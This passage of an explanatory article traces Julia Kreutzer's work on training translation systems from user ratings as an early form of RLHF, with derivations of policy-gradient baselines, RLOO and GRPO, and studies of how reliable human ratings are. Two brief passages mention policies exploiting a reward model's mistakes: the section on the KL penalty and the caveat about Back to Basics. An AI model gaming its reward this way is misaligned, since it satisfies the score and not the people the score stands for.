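# Julia Kreutzer on translation feedback as an early form of RLHF

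## Kreutzer's claim and the two histories of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. It became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a text predictor, into a model that follows instructions, and then released ChatGPT. By then, Julia Kreutzer, a researcher in natural language processing, had written a doctorate on training translation systems from their users' ratings. On her personal website, she says she used reinforcement learning to "turn weak supervision signals from users into meaningful updates" for a translation system, and adds in brackets, "RLHF before it was cool".

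Kreutzer defended her thesis at Heidelberg University in March 2020 and then joined the Google Translate team in Montreal. She is now a senior research scientist at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, according to Mila's profile page *Julia Kreutzer*.

Her remark is a joke, but it contains two checkable claims, that her work with translations came before AI companies' work with chatbots and that both are the same kind of work.

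### Learning from two stars

Translation systems normally learn from reference translations, which professional translators or skilled bilinguals have to write. Kreutzer's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* (2020), starts from the fact that most users of a translation service cannot write these, but can tell whether the output makes sense or got them what they needed. Facebook and eBay already had star-rating buttons for their translations, though Kreutzer found it unclear whether either company used the ratings to improve its system.

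Suppose a user gives a translated sentence 2 stars out of 5, and the system has to learn from that rating alone. With a reference translation, it could compare word by word and find that "bank" should have been "bench". The rating doesn't show which word was wrong or how another translation would have been rated. This is called bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because a gambler learns only what the chosen machine paid out.

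The model being trained is called the policy. It is a probability distribution π(y|x) over possible outputs y given an input x. An output's score is called its reward, and training shifts probability towards outputs that score well. This usually takes more scores than people are willing to give. One remedy is a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements to score new outputs in people's place. Kreutzer's translation papers call it a reward estimator.

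Learning is online if the ratings are for outputs the current model has just produced, and offline if they come from a log of earlier outputs. Kreutzer notes in the thesis that companies with a running product often prefer offline learning.

Researchers can also simulate user feedback by scoring the system's output against a reference translation and giving the system only the score. The usual metric is BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference on a scale from 0 to 100. The first part of Kreutzer's thesis uses simulated feedback of this kind. Human judgements come in the second part, from eBay customers and a smaller rating study, so only part of the thesis is RLHF in the strict sense.

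### The three stages and their counterparts in translation

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-stage method that was used to train InstructGPT and became standard for language models.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The training set had about 13,000 prompts. Translation systems already had this stage on a far larger scale, since ordinary training on millions of reference translations is also supervised learning. Kreutzer's experiments started with a policy trained this way and then used feedback to adapt it, for instance to a new subject area.

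The second stage builds the reward model. Labelers ranked several outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and the model learned to predict their choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give the training loss for a pair of outputs. If people preferred y₊ to y₋, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)$$

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If both outputs get the same score, the predicted probability of the human's choice is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred output scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Only the difference between the scores matters.

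The reward estimator in the translation work does the same job. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, studied both five-point ratings and choices between two translations as data for training the estimator. Later readers mostly remember the ratings. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) uses Kreutzer's 2018 work as an example of numerical feedback and the OpenAI papers as examples of ranking. The translation researchers also tried training the policy directly on the collected ratings, without an estimator, which the InstructGPT recipe does not do.

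In the third stage the policy answers new prompts, about 31,000 in InstructGPT's case and none of them with human labels. The reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning pushes the scores up. The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose method from work on games and simulated robots. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

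The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the one from the first stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single output the penalty is β times log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so an output that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model gets a penalty of about 2.3β. Without this term, the policy can learn to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

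Kreutzer's thesis centers on reinforcement learning against human ratings, or against an estimator trained on them, using simpler algorithms than PPO. The KL penalty is the one piece without a clear counterpart in her work. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) brought it into RLHF for language models from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had trained models on music and dialogue. The starting models also differ a good deal, since InstructGPT began as a general-purpose model that could attempt almost any text task, while Kreutzer's systems could only translate.

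### What Kreutzer has said in public

There is better evidence than a line on a website that Kreutzer saw her work this way early on. In April 2019, five months before Ziegler and colleagues published, she gave a talk, the University of Maryland's *Improving Neural Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2019). Her biography in the announcement said that she brought reinforcement learning into such models "in order to adapt these models to human preferences". In July 2020 she gave a talk with practically the same abstract under a new title, NAVER LABS Europe's *Reinforcement learning with human feedback for neural machine translation* (2020). The first part of that title differs from the now-standard name, "reinforcement learning from human feedback", only in its preposition. ChatGPT was still more than two years away, so whatever one makes of her claim, she did not relabel old work after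 RLHF became fashionable.

Heidelberg University's page *Dr. Julia Kreutzer* lists a workshop paper from the same year, *Learning from Human Feedback: Challenges for Real-World Reinforcement Learning in NLP*. The paper is about learning from stored logs of user interactions.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a written lineage. It argues that RLHF for language models can do without most of PPO's machinery. Kreutzer is the fifth of its eight authors, so its claims belong to the whole group. It cites her translation papers for treating a whole output as one action and for the noisiness of human preferences. It also cites them for a way of turning rewards into ordinary supervised training, which it says had worked on language problems "before RLHF with LLMs". But it credits the RLHF pipeline for language models to Ziegler and colleagues. Arash Ahmadian,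 the first author, did not bring up translation on the podcast TalkRL, where he said the project began when he read OpenAI's papers and could not see why they used PPO.

Kreutzer does not seem to have argued the case at length in any talk, interview or essay since 2022. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument, that developers of language models are running into problems that translation researchers solved long ago. But it is about evaluation, specifically significance tests, sample sizes and the damage done by machine-translated test questions. Readers have to piece together the argument about RLHF from the technical papers.

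### The more familiar history

In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes a textbook on RLHF, gives the history of RLHF that most newcomers will hear. His account has three steps, none of which includes translation.

It starts in 2008 with TAMER, a system by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in which people scored an agent's actions and the agent learned a reward from the scores. It then moves to a 2017 paper in which Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare stretches of an agent's behaviour in Atari games and simulated robot tasks, trained a reward model on the choices, and used it to train the agent. The third entry is a paper by Ziegler and colleagues, which Lambert calls the first RLHF on language models. They took a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and asked labelers to pick the best of four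 continuations of a text. For a task like making the text sound positive, 5,000 choices were enough to train a model whose output people clearly preferred to the original model's.

The people in this history had different goals from Kreutzer's. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, preferences became central because the alignment community wanted a way to optimize for goals as complicated as "human values". Stiennon and colleagues likewise say they were partly motivated by longer-term worries about misaligned AI. Kreutzer's thesis is about users who want a translation product to suit their own texts and have little time to give feedback. She remarks that such feedback gives people a way to control what a model produces, but she is not writing about AI risk.

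Whether Lambert is right to call Ziegler and colleagues' work the "first RLHF on language models" depends on what counts as a language model. Lambert defines one in his slides as a model that assigns probabilities to text, which a neural translation system also does, given a source sentence. By that definition, Kreutzer and her co-authors were first, since their paper on human ratings appeared in July 2018, fourteen months before Ziegler's. If the term means a large pretrained model for general use, Lambert is right. Ziegler and colleagues describe their contribution in this narrower way, as combining recent advances in pretraining with learning from human preferences.

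### Precedence and influence

Kreutzer's translation work came before the language-model work, but not before RLHF itself. Christiano's paper came out a year before the 2018 translation papers, and TAMER nine years before that. Kreutzer and colleagues cite Christiano's paper, and their work looks like an early branch of the same line of research.

Kreutzer's work came earlier, but that does not show that anyone built on it. Her supervisor, Stefan Riezler, suggests that someone did. In his course slides, *Software Project* (Riezler, 2023), he cites three papers for ChatGPT's fine-tuning by RLHF: Christiano and colleagues; Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler; and Ouyang and colleagues. Riezler co-wrote the second, and a citation on a slide does not show which ideas came from where. The slides are good evidence that the Heidelberg group sees its work as part of this lineage, but weak evidence about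 what OpenAI did.

OpenAI's own papers are better evidence. Ziegler and colleagues knew Kreutzer's 2018 work, since they cite it in one sentence among experiments that used human evaluations as rewards, and describe it as "off-policy reward learning for translation". Off-policy means that the rated outputs came from a model other than the one being trained, which fits her study of stored eBay ratings. But when Ziegler and colleagues explain their own method, they take the human comparisons from Christiano and the KL penalty from Jaques, and nothing from translation.

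Stiennon and colleagues list translation, with two references, among the fields where researchers had already used human feedback as a reward. They say they follow Ziegler's paper and one on summarization by Florian Böhm and colleagues.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI use the strongest wording, which, taken at face value, acknowledges the influence of translation research. They trace RLHF back to Christiano's work on robots and Atari games, then write that the later work on summarization was "in turn influenced by" similar work in other fields. For translation, they name Kreutzer's 2018 work and a 2016 paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues.

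The sentence is weak evidence of influence. It covers six fields and about ten papers, and it closely follows the list in the summarization paper, which has "used" in place of "influenced". The list is also careless, since it groups Bahdanau's work with Kreutzer's even though his system learned from automatic scores rather than from people. Kreutzer makes this distinction in her thesis when she separates her aim from his, and someone who had taken a method from either of them would probably not have grouped them together. By their own account, the OpenAI teams knew of the translation work and counted it as background, and they took the parts of their method from elsewhere.

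## Whole outputs as single actions, and how much variance matters

Comparing the learning rules is a better way to tell whether OpenAI and the translation researchers were solving the same problem with the same tools, since citations cannot show this.

### One sentence, one score, one update

Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, had a translation system learn in a loop. In each round the system receives a sentence x, samples one translation y from its own distribution p(y|x), receives one score for it, and updates its parameters θ:

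$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\,\Delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y|x)$$

Δ(y) is a loss, for instance the negative of a BLEU-like score, and γ is the step size. Moving the parameters along the gradient of log p(y|x) makes y more likely. All else equal, a translation that scores 0.8 moves the parameters twice as far as one that scores 0.4. Apart from the sign convention, this is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

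The system still writes its translation word by word, so log p(y|x) is a sum over the words. But training treats the whole output as one action, so every word gets the same Δ. If a 20-word translation scores badly because of "bank", the other 19 words get the same penalty. These undeserved penalties average out only over many samples.

It does average out to the right thing. Since ∇p equals p∇log p, the gradient of the expected loss is

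$$\nabla \sum_y p(y|x)\,\Delta(y) = \sum_y p(y|x)\,\Delta(y)\,\nabla \log p(y|x)$$

The right-hand side is the average of the updates the system makes when it samples from its own distribution. Each update is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient, even though it uses only one score and no information about how the user arrived at it. The weakness of this estimate is its variance, because an update from a single sample can be far from the true gradient.

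### Why subtracting a baseline is free

Suppose the system has only two candidate translations, each with probability one half, which score 0.8 and 0.6. A single parameter shifts probability between them, so the gradient of log p is 0.5 for the better translation and −0.5 for the worse one. Sampling the better one gives an update of 0.4, and sampling the worse one gives −0.3. The average update is 0.05, which correctly makes the better translation more likely, but half of the updates make it less likely, and all of them are far too large compared with the average.

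With 0.7 subtracted from both scores, the better translation gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the worse one gives −0.1 × −0.5 = 0.05. This removes the noise without changing the average.

The average stays the same for any baseline b that does not depend on the sampled output, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log p(y|x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla p(y|x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

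Real systems have far more than two outputs, so some noise always remains. Kreutzer and colleagues used the average loss so far as the baseline. They describe it as a control variate, a device from Monte Carlo simulation. To estimate the mean of a noisy quantity X, one takes a second quantity Y that moves with X and has a known mean, and subtracts c times Y's deviation from that mean. The variance becomes

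$$\mathrm{Var}(X) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

which is smaller than Var(X) if X and Y are correlated strongly enough. They also tried a second control variate, the gradient of log p itself, with a separate coefficient c for every parameter.

For the experiments they simulated the user with gGLEU, a relative of BLEU for single sentences. The system translated from French to English and had to adapt from European Parliament proceedings to news commentary and TED talks. These are the BLEU results for the models that split rare words into smaller units:

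| | News commentary | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 27.20 | 24.35 |
| Gain, no control variate | 2.89 | 4.18 |
| Gain, gradient of log p as control variate | 3.00 | 4.16 |
| Gain, average-reward baseline | 4.08 | 5.89 |

The simple baseline added 1.2 to 1.7 points, and the more elaborate control variate added almost nothing. The variance above is smallest at c = Cov(X,Y)/Var(Y), but the paper has Var(X) in the denominator, both in the theory and in the description of the implementation. If the code did the same, the coefficient had the wrong scale, which may explain why the control variate helped so little.

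Ordinary training on reference translations of the news text reached 33.31, a gain of 6.11. The system with the baseline got two thirds of that gain from scores alone. It also lost less on parliamentary text, its original subject, where it fell from 31.81 to 29.88 while the system trained on references fell to 27.14. A variant that learned from preferences between two translations, which is more like later RLHF, did worse. It gained at most 1.79 points on news and nothing significant on TED talks.

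All of this requires a good starting model. A system with random parameters and a vocabulary of 30,000 words will practically never produce a sentence that scores above zero, and a score of zero leaves the parameters unchanged. Kreutzer and colleagues started from a system that had already learned from 1.6 million sentence pairs.

### Did the reward do the work?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, ran a control experiment that casts doubt on gains like these. They used REINFORCE to continue training a pretrained German–English system. Its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with a BLEU-based reward, and to 30.72 when every output, good or bad, received a reward of 1.

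A constant reward contains no information, and by the identity above its average update is zero. Choshen and colleagues attribute the gain to what they call the peakiness effect. Each update makes the sampled token more likely. Most sampled tokens are ones the model already favored, so over a limited run these tokens gain probability whatever the reward. A more peaked distribution can raise BLEU by itself.

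They also simulated choosing a single token from a vocabulary of about 30,000, where one correct token earned the highest reward. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made that token the most likely one only if it had started as the second most likely. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed in a million steps. In their real system, when the top-ranked token was wrong, the correct one ranked fourth or lower about half of the time. On this view, reinforcement learning can do little beyond refining a model that is already nearly right.

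The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that reinforcement learning had trouble improving on strong systems, and that one team's gains in BLEU disappeared when people judged the translations.

If Choshen and colleagues were right in general, a model learning from people would keep translating as it did before, whatever its users said. One of their findings also directly contradicts the 2017 paper. Their system stopped learning when they subtracted a baseline to center the rewards on zero, whereas Kreutzer and colleagues found the baseline to be the most useful addition.

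In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) suspected that the earlier test had left the model little to learn, because it gave feedback on data the model had already trained on. They compared training in the familiar domain with adaptation to a new one. In the familiar domain the gains were tiny, from 34.12 BLEU to 34.40 with an average-reward baseline. In the new domain the same method raised the score from 20.35 to 24.53. Plain policy gradient reached 22.62, and simply rescaling the rewards so that some became negative raised that to 23.50. The constant reward made the distribution more peaked than any other variant, but the score stayed at 20.35. Even with a lower learning rate, it gained only 0.09.

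That is convincing evidence for the main point, that the reward matters when the feedback contains something new. The evidence on exploration is more mixed. Sampling more widely helped lift correct tokens out of the lowest ranks in the familiar domain, but in the new domain it lowered the score to 21.58, while sampling more narrowly raised it to 23.82. The narrower setting also produced a more peaked distribution, so peakiness may well account for some of the gains. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also did not reproduce the original surprising result, since their constant reward gained 0.01 in the familiar domain where Choshen and colleagues had gained 0.41.

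### From translation to language models

Both sides of this dispute accepted that a pretrained model samples from a narrow set of likely outputs. Choshen and colleagues considered this a handicap because the model seldom produces anything new. In "Back to Basics", Ahmadian and colleagues used the same fact to argue for simpler RLHF. They reasoned that if probability is concentrated on a few tokens at each step, gradient estimates should not vary wildly, so much of PPO's protection against variance is unnecessary.

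PPO treats each token as an action and each unfinished text as a state. A second network, the critic, learns to predict from an unfinished text how much reward is still to come. But the reward model scores only the finished text, so the only signal before then is the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Once a token is chosen, the next state is also certain, since it is the old text plus that token. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that the task reduces to a bandit problem in which the prompt is the only state and the full response is the only action. They cite the 2017 translation paper and another from the same year by Khanh Nguyen and colleagues for this step.

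The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. So if every token gets the same final reward, treating the whole response as one action gives the same gradient as treating each token as an action. The gradients differ when the algorithm uses the critic's reward estimates for unfinished responses.

PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much it relies on those guesses. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 4 halfway through a summary and 5 after the next token, and the finished summary gets 2. At λ = 0, the token's credit is the change in the prediction, 5 − 4 = 1. At λ = 1, it is the actual reward minus the earlier prediction, 2 − 4 = −2. The first method is less noisy because it ignores later tokens and the final reward, but errors in the critic's predictions bias it.

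Ahmadian and colleagues trained a model at λ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with λ and was highest at λ = 1, the setting with no bias and the most variance. Clipping, PPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy, took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it either made no difference or helped slightly. With λ = 1 and without clipping and the related correction for stale samples, PPO becomes vanilla policy gradient, which still works token by token but uses its second network only as a baseline.

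Unbiased baselines carried over from translation. The moving-average baseline that Ahmadian and colleagues used for REINFORCE is essentially the one from the 2017 paper, though both papers credit it to Williams. Accepting bias to reduce variance did not help.

### Four samples instead of one

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) has a better baseline than the moving average. It comes from a 2019 paper by Wouter Kool and colleagues with the apt title "Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!" The model writes k responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others:

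$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

A is the advantage, which replaces the raw reward in the update. Say four responses to the same prompt get rewards of 9, 6, 3 and 0. The baseline for the first is the average of the other three, (6 + 3 + 0)/3 = 3, and the baselines for the others are 4, 5 and 6. The advantages are 6, 2, −2 and −6, so the update makes the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely. Leaving out a response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, as the proof of unbiasedness requires. The baseline also adjusts to the prompt. A moving average over all prompts would give a decent answer to a hard question a negative advantage just because answers to easier questions usually get higher rewards.

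Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, and HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The figures are the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's. The two base models, Pythia and Llama, each have about 7 billion parameters.

| Method | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
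| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Treating whole outputs instead of tokens as actions (the second row to the third) adds only 0.3 to 3 points. Its main benefit is that training no longer needs a second network in memory. Most of the improvement comes from dropping PPO's extra components and sampling several responses.

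The largest gap, on HH with Llama, may not be a fair measure of PPO. The PPO model's answers there averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, which suggests that the PPO run went wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues also did not check GPT-4's verdicts against human judges or study how far the policies exploited the reward model's mistakes. A more effective optimizer might exploit those mistakes sooner.

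Kiegeland and Kreutzer also tested minimum risk training, an older translation method that samples several outputs and weighs their rewards against one another. With five samples per sentence, it scored 27.08 BLEU in the new domain, compared with 24.53 for the single-sample method with a baseline. Choshen and colleagues had proved that the common version of minimum risk training is biased, so a biased estimator beat the unbiased ones here, though it also had five times as many samples.

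Kiegeland and Kreutzer remarked that the method suits human feedback poorly. A user would have to rate five translations of every sentence. A reward model avoids this problem because it can score the extra responses itself, which only takes some computing time.

### PPO, GRPO and longer tasks

A larger comparison supports the case against PPO, with some reservations. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) carried out more than 3,500 training runs at Google. They call the search for good settings in "Back to Basics" "somewhat limited", so they gave each algorithm the same computing budget and asked its inventors which settings to vary. REINFORCE with a baseline finished in the top group and PPO did not, although REINFORCE did not win on every measure. The test did not include RLOO. The models had only 2 billion parameters, and the judge, a larger model, was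 right about 70% of the time. In his explainer *REINFORCE*, Cameron Wolfe makes a more cautious claim than "Back to Basics", saying only that the simpler methods perform similarly to PPO.

The top group also included group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Like RLOO, GRPO samples a group of responses and has no critic, but its baseline is the average reward of the whole group, including the response being scored. For rewards of 9, 6, 3 and 0, that average is 4.5 and the differences from it are 4.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −4.5, which are three quarters of RLOO's advantages. The original version then divides these by the group's standard deviation, about 3.35, to get 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Rewards of 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0 would produce the same update after this division, so small differences on one prompt count as much as large ones on another. GRPO also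 keeps PPO's clipping.

Ahmadian said on TalkRL in 2024 that the bandit view fits a single reward at the end, but that code and mathematics, where one can score each line or equation, would probably favor methods that use intermediate rewards. But DeepSeek trained R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, using GRPO with rewards mainly for correct final answers, and the model learned to write long chains of reasoning without a score for each step.

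Rewards given at the end fail when the model never reaches a correct answer. If a problem has ten dependent steps and the model gets each one right half of the time, only one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. In nearly every group of attempts, all rewards are then zero, and therefore all advantages are too. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describes AdaBack, a method that shows the model the beginning of a correct solution and adjusts how much it reveals according to past rewards. With eight of the ten steps given, one attempt in four would succeed. On some tasks with long chains of dependent steps, AdaBack worked where both supervised training and ordinary reinforcement learning failed to generalize. It gives the model a better starting point, as pretraining did for the translation systems of 2017, and does not need a score for every token.

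The single-action view fits agents that use tools less well. When an agent runs a program, its next input depends on the program's output as well as on its own tokens, so the assumption that nothing unpredictable happens between tokens no longer holds. One score for the whole run still gives an unbiased gradient, because the program's behavior does not depend on the model's parameters. But the score now also reflects chance, which can have a large effect over several hundred steps. In such tasks, a critic that scores individual steps could again reduce variance enough to justify some bias.

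## How reliable human judgements are

These learning rules all assume that a score reflects the quality of the output. That assumption is fairly safe in a simulation, but Kreutzer learned how much depends on it during an internship at eBay, where customers gave the scores.

### Star ratings on eBay

eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish. Customers who moved the mouse over a title saw the original and five stars for rating the translation. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, had 148,000 of these ratings, for about 70,000 titles. They used them to train a system that had never seen product titles and started at 28.38 BLEU. Two methods for learning from stored ratings took it to 28.19 and 28.41. They then shuffled the ratings among the titles and ran the first method again. It reached 28.19, exactly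 as before, so the system had learned nothing from the customers' opinions.

The methods worked with scores simulated from reference translations, reaching 30.19 and 31.11, and shuffling those scores removed the gain. This suggests that the customer ratings were the problem, but the two tests also used different translations. The simulated scores were for the starting system's own translations, while customers had rated those of eBay's production system.

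To check the customers' ratings, three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles. Their average ratings had almost no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). For example, customers had given one star to a title for bean seeds that the annotators rated 4.66 on average. The annotators hardly agreed with one another either. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.12. Three other annotators had the easier task of accepting or rejecting 2,000 customer ratings. They agreed more, with a kappa of 0.45, and accepted 42% of the ratings, mostly high ones.

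Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that customers were sometimes rating the photo, the product or the whole purchase. Some may have given false ratings on purpose.

The stored translations were useful even without the ratings, because the production system could already translate product titles. Training on all of its translations as if they were correct raised the score to 34.47. Training on only the five-star translations gave 34.35.

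Searches were a better source of feedback. When a customer types a query in Spanish, eBay translates it into English, finds matching products and translates their titles into Spanish. If the customer clicks on a title, the query shows which words that customer would use for the product. One customer searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title in which the system had translated "lock" as "cerradura", which means a door lock. Kreutzer and colleagues collected about 164,000 such clicks and rewarded the system for using words from the query.

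The resulting system scored 34.52 BLEU, 6 points above the starting system. But nearly all of that gain came from the stored translations, since training on the clicked titles without any reward gave 34.39. The feedback made more difference to the share of query words that appeared in the translated title, which was 46% for the starting system, 63% after training without the reward and 68% with it. The system learned to call a drill "taladro", as customers did, instead of "perforadora". It also mistranslated the foundation in a makeup set as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation.

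### Rating one translation or choosing between two

The eBay study did not settle whether people could judge translations more reliably under better conditions. In their second 2018 study, Kreutzer and colleagues recruited university students fluent in German and English. They took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two machine translations. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 students chose the better translation in each pair or stated no preference. A quarter of the items appeared twice, to test whether each student would judge them the same way both times.

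The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the ratings were unrelated to the items. Alpha was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the choices, so the students disagreed about three quarters as much as they would have by chance.

Raters disagreed partly because they used the scale differently. A strict rater may give three translations 1, 2 and 3 where a lenient one gives 3, 4 and 5, though both rank them in the same order. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore standardized the ratings by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation, which would give both raters here scores of −1, 0 and 1. This raised alpha to 0.28, but the same correction can't be applied to choices between translations.

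They then dropped the students who had contradicted themselves most on the repeated items. That left 8 raters with an alpha of 0.51 in the rating task, and 5 with an alpha of 0.39 in the pairwise task.

Before this filtering, the students' average agreement with themselves was higher for choices (0.51) than for ratings (0.40), but the difference was not statistically significant. They also found choosing slightly easier. Those who gave ratings had trouble weighing different kinds of errors, and those who made choices had trouble when the two translations were similar or equally bad.

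### From judgements to a better translation system

Kreutzer and colleagues trained a reward estimator on each kind of feedback. For the ratings, they used regression, minimizing the squared difference between the predicted score and the average human score. For the choices, they used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer the first translation is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), as in the reward model for InstructGPT. The only difference is that their estimator learned to predict the share of students who preferred each translation, instead of a single person's choice.

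They tested both estimators on 1,314 new translations by correlating each estimator's scores with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into the reference. Better translations need fewer edits, so the correlations are negative, but the table omits the minus signs. The last column gives the BLEU score of a system after training with each estimator. The system scored 27.0 before this training.

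| Feedback | Alpha between raters | Rank correlation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized ratings | 0.28 | 0.219 | 28.1 |
| Standardized ratings, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.234 | 28.1 |
| Choices | 0.24 | 0.131 | 27.8 |
| Choices, 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.126 | – |

Training directly on the 800 average ratings, without an estimator, reached only 27.5. The estimator helped because it could score any number of new translations.

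Oddly, filtering the raters nearly doubled alpha for the ratings but did nothing for the translations. Kreutzer and colleagues put this down to the small improvement in the estimator. A likely reason for that small improvement is that they trained on averages over all raters, and averages are much more reliable than individual ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result from psychological testing, estimates the reliability of an average of n raters from the reliability ρ of one:

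$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Using alpha for ρ, the average of 16 raters has a reliability of 0.86 (alpha 0.28), and the average of the 8 raters left after filtering has a reliability of 0.89 (alpha 0.51). Removing half the raters therefore hardly improved the average. For the choices, reliability fell from 0.81 with 14 raters (alpha 0.24) to 0.76 with 5 (alpha 0.39), so filtering probably made the average worse. The small drop in the correlation is consistent with this.

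Averaging many ratings also explains why the students' noisy ratings worked nearly as well as a perfect judge's. An estimator trained on simulated scores for the same translations led to 28.2 BLEU, only 0.1 more than the one trained on human ratings. But very few products can get 16 people to rate every output, and eBay had about two ratings per title.

To prevent overfitting, Kreutzer and colleagues supplemented the human ratings with 90,000 automatically scored translations from other subject areas, and drew about 80% of the training batches from these translations. Some of the gain may therefore come from the automatic scores rather than the human ratings.

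### The case against pairwise preferences

Two years later, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) used these results to criticize the kind of RLHF that OpenAI was developing. They complained of "a lot of blanket statements" about the advantages of pairwise comparisons. They wrote that Christiano, Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues had all promoted comparisons without evaluating their reliability. The belief that comparisons are easier to judge had "turned out to be false" in translation, where alpha was 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons.

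This claim is much stronger than the one in the 2018 paper, where Kreutzer and colleagues called the two tasks comparably reliable. Before standardizing and filtering, choices were slightly more reliable than ratings. Standardizing made ratings more reliable, but the difference was still not statistically significant. Ratings reached 0.51 and choices 0.39 only after the least consistent raters were filtered out, with different cutoffs for the two tasks. When Kreutzer and colleagues dropped the most disputed items instead, the order reversed, with 0.35 for choices and 0.32 for ratings. The 2020 paper also wrongly attributes the 0.39 to the removal of disputed items. All these results come from 30 or fewer students and one language pair.

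The better argument for ratings is that the estimator learned more from them than from pairwise preferences. Unreliable raters don't explain the difference, because the pairwise estimator had the same 0.131 correlation with simulated preferences as with human ones. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected overfitting to the small dataset. There were only 400 pairs, compared with 800 ratings, and a choice between two bad translations doesn't show that both are bad.

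The demand for evaluations was fair, but the complaint that they were missing was not quite accurate. Stiennon and colleagues had reported that their labelers agreed with the researchers on about 77% of comparisons. Chance agreement between two options is 50%, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54. The 2018 study added a direct comparison of the two kinds of feedback on the same outputs.

### Noise that averages out

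In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) distorted simulated scores in three ways to test how much noise a learning system can tolerate. They rounded the scores to a few levels, as star ratings do. They added random noise matched to crowdworkers' ratings of 7,200 translations, in which a translation averaging 50 out of 100 could easily get a 20 or an 80. They also raised scores between 0 and 1 to a power to imitate harsh or generous raters. At a power of 4, a score of 0.3 falls to 0.008.

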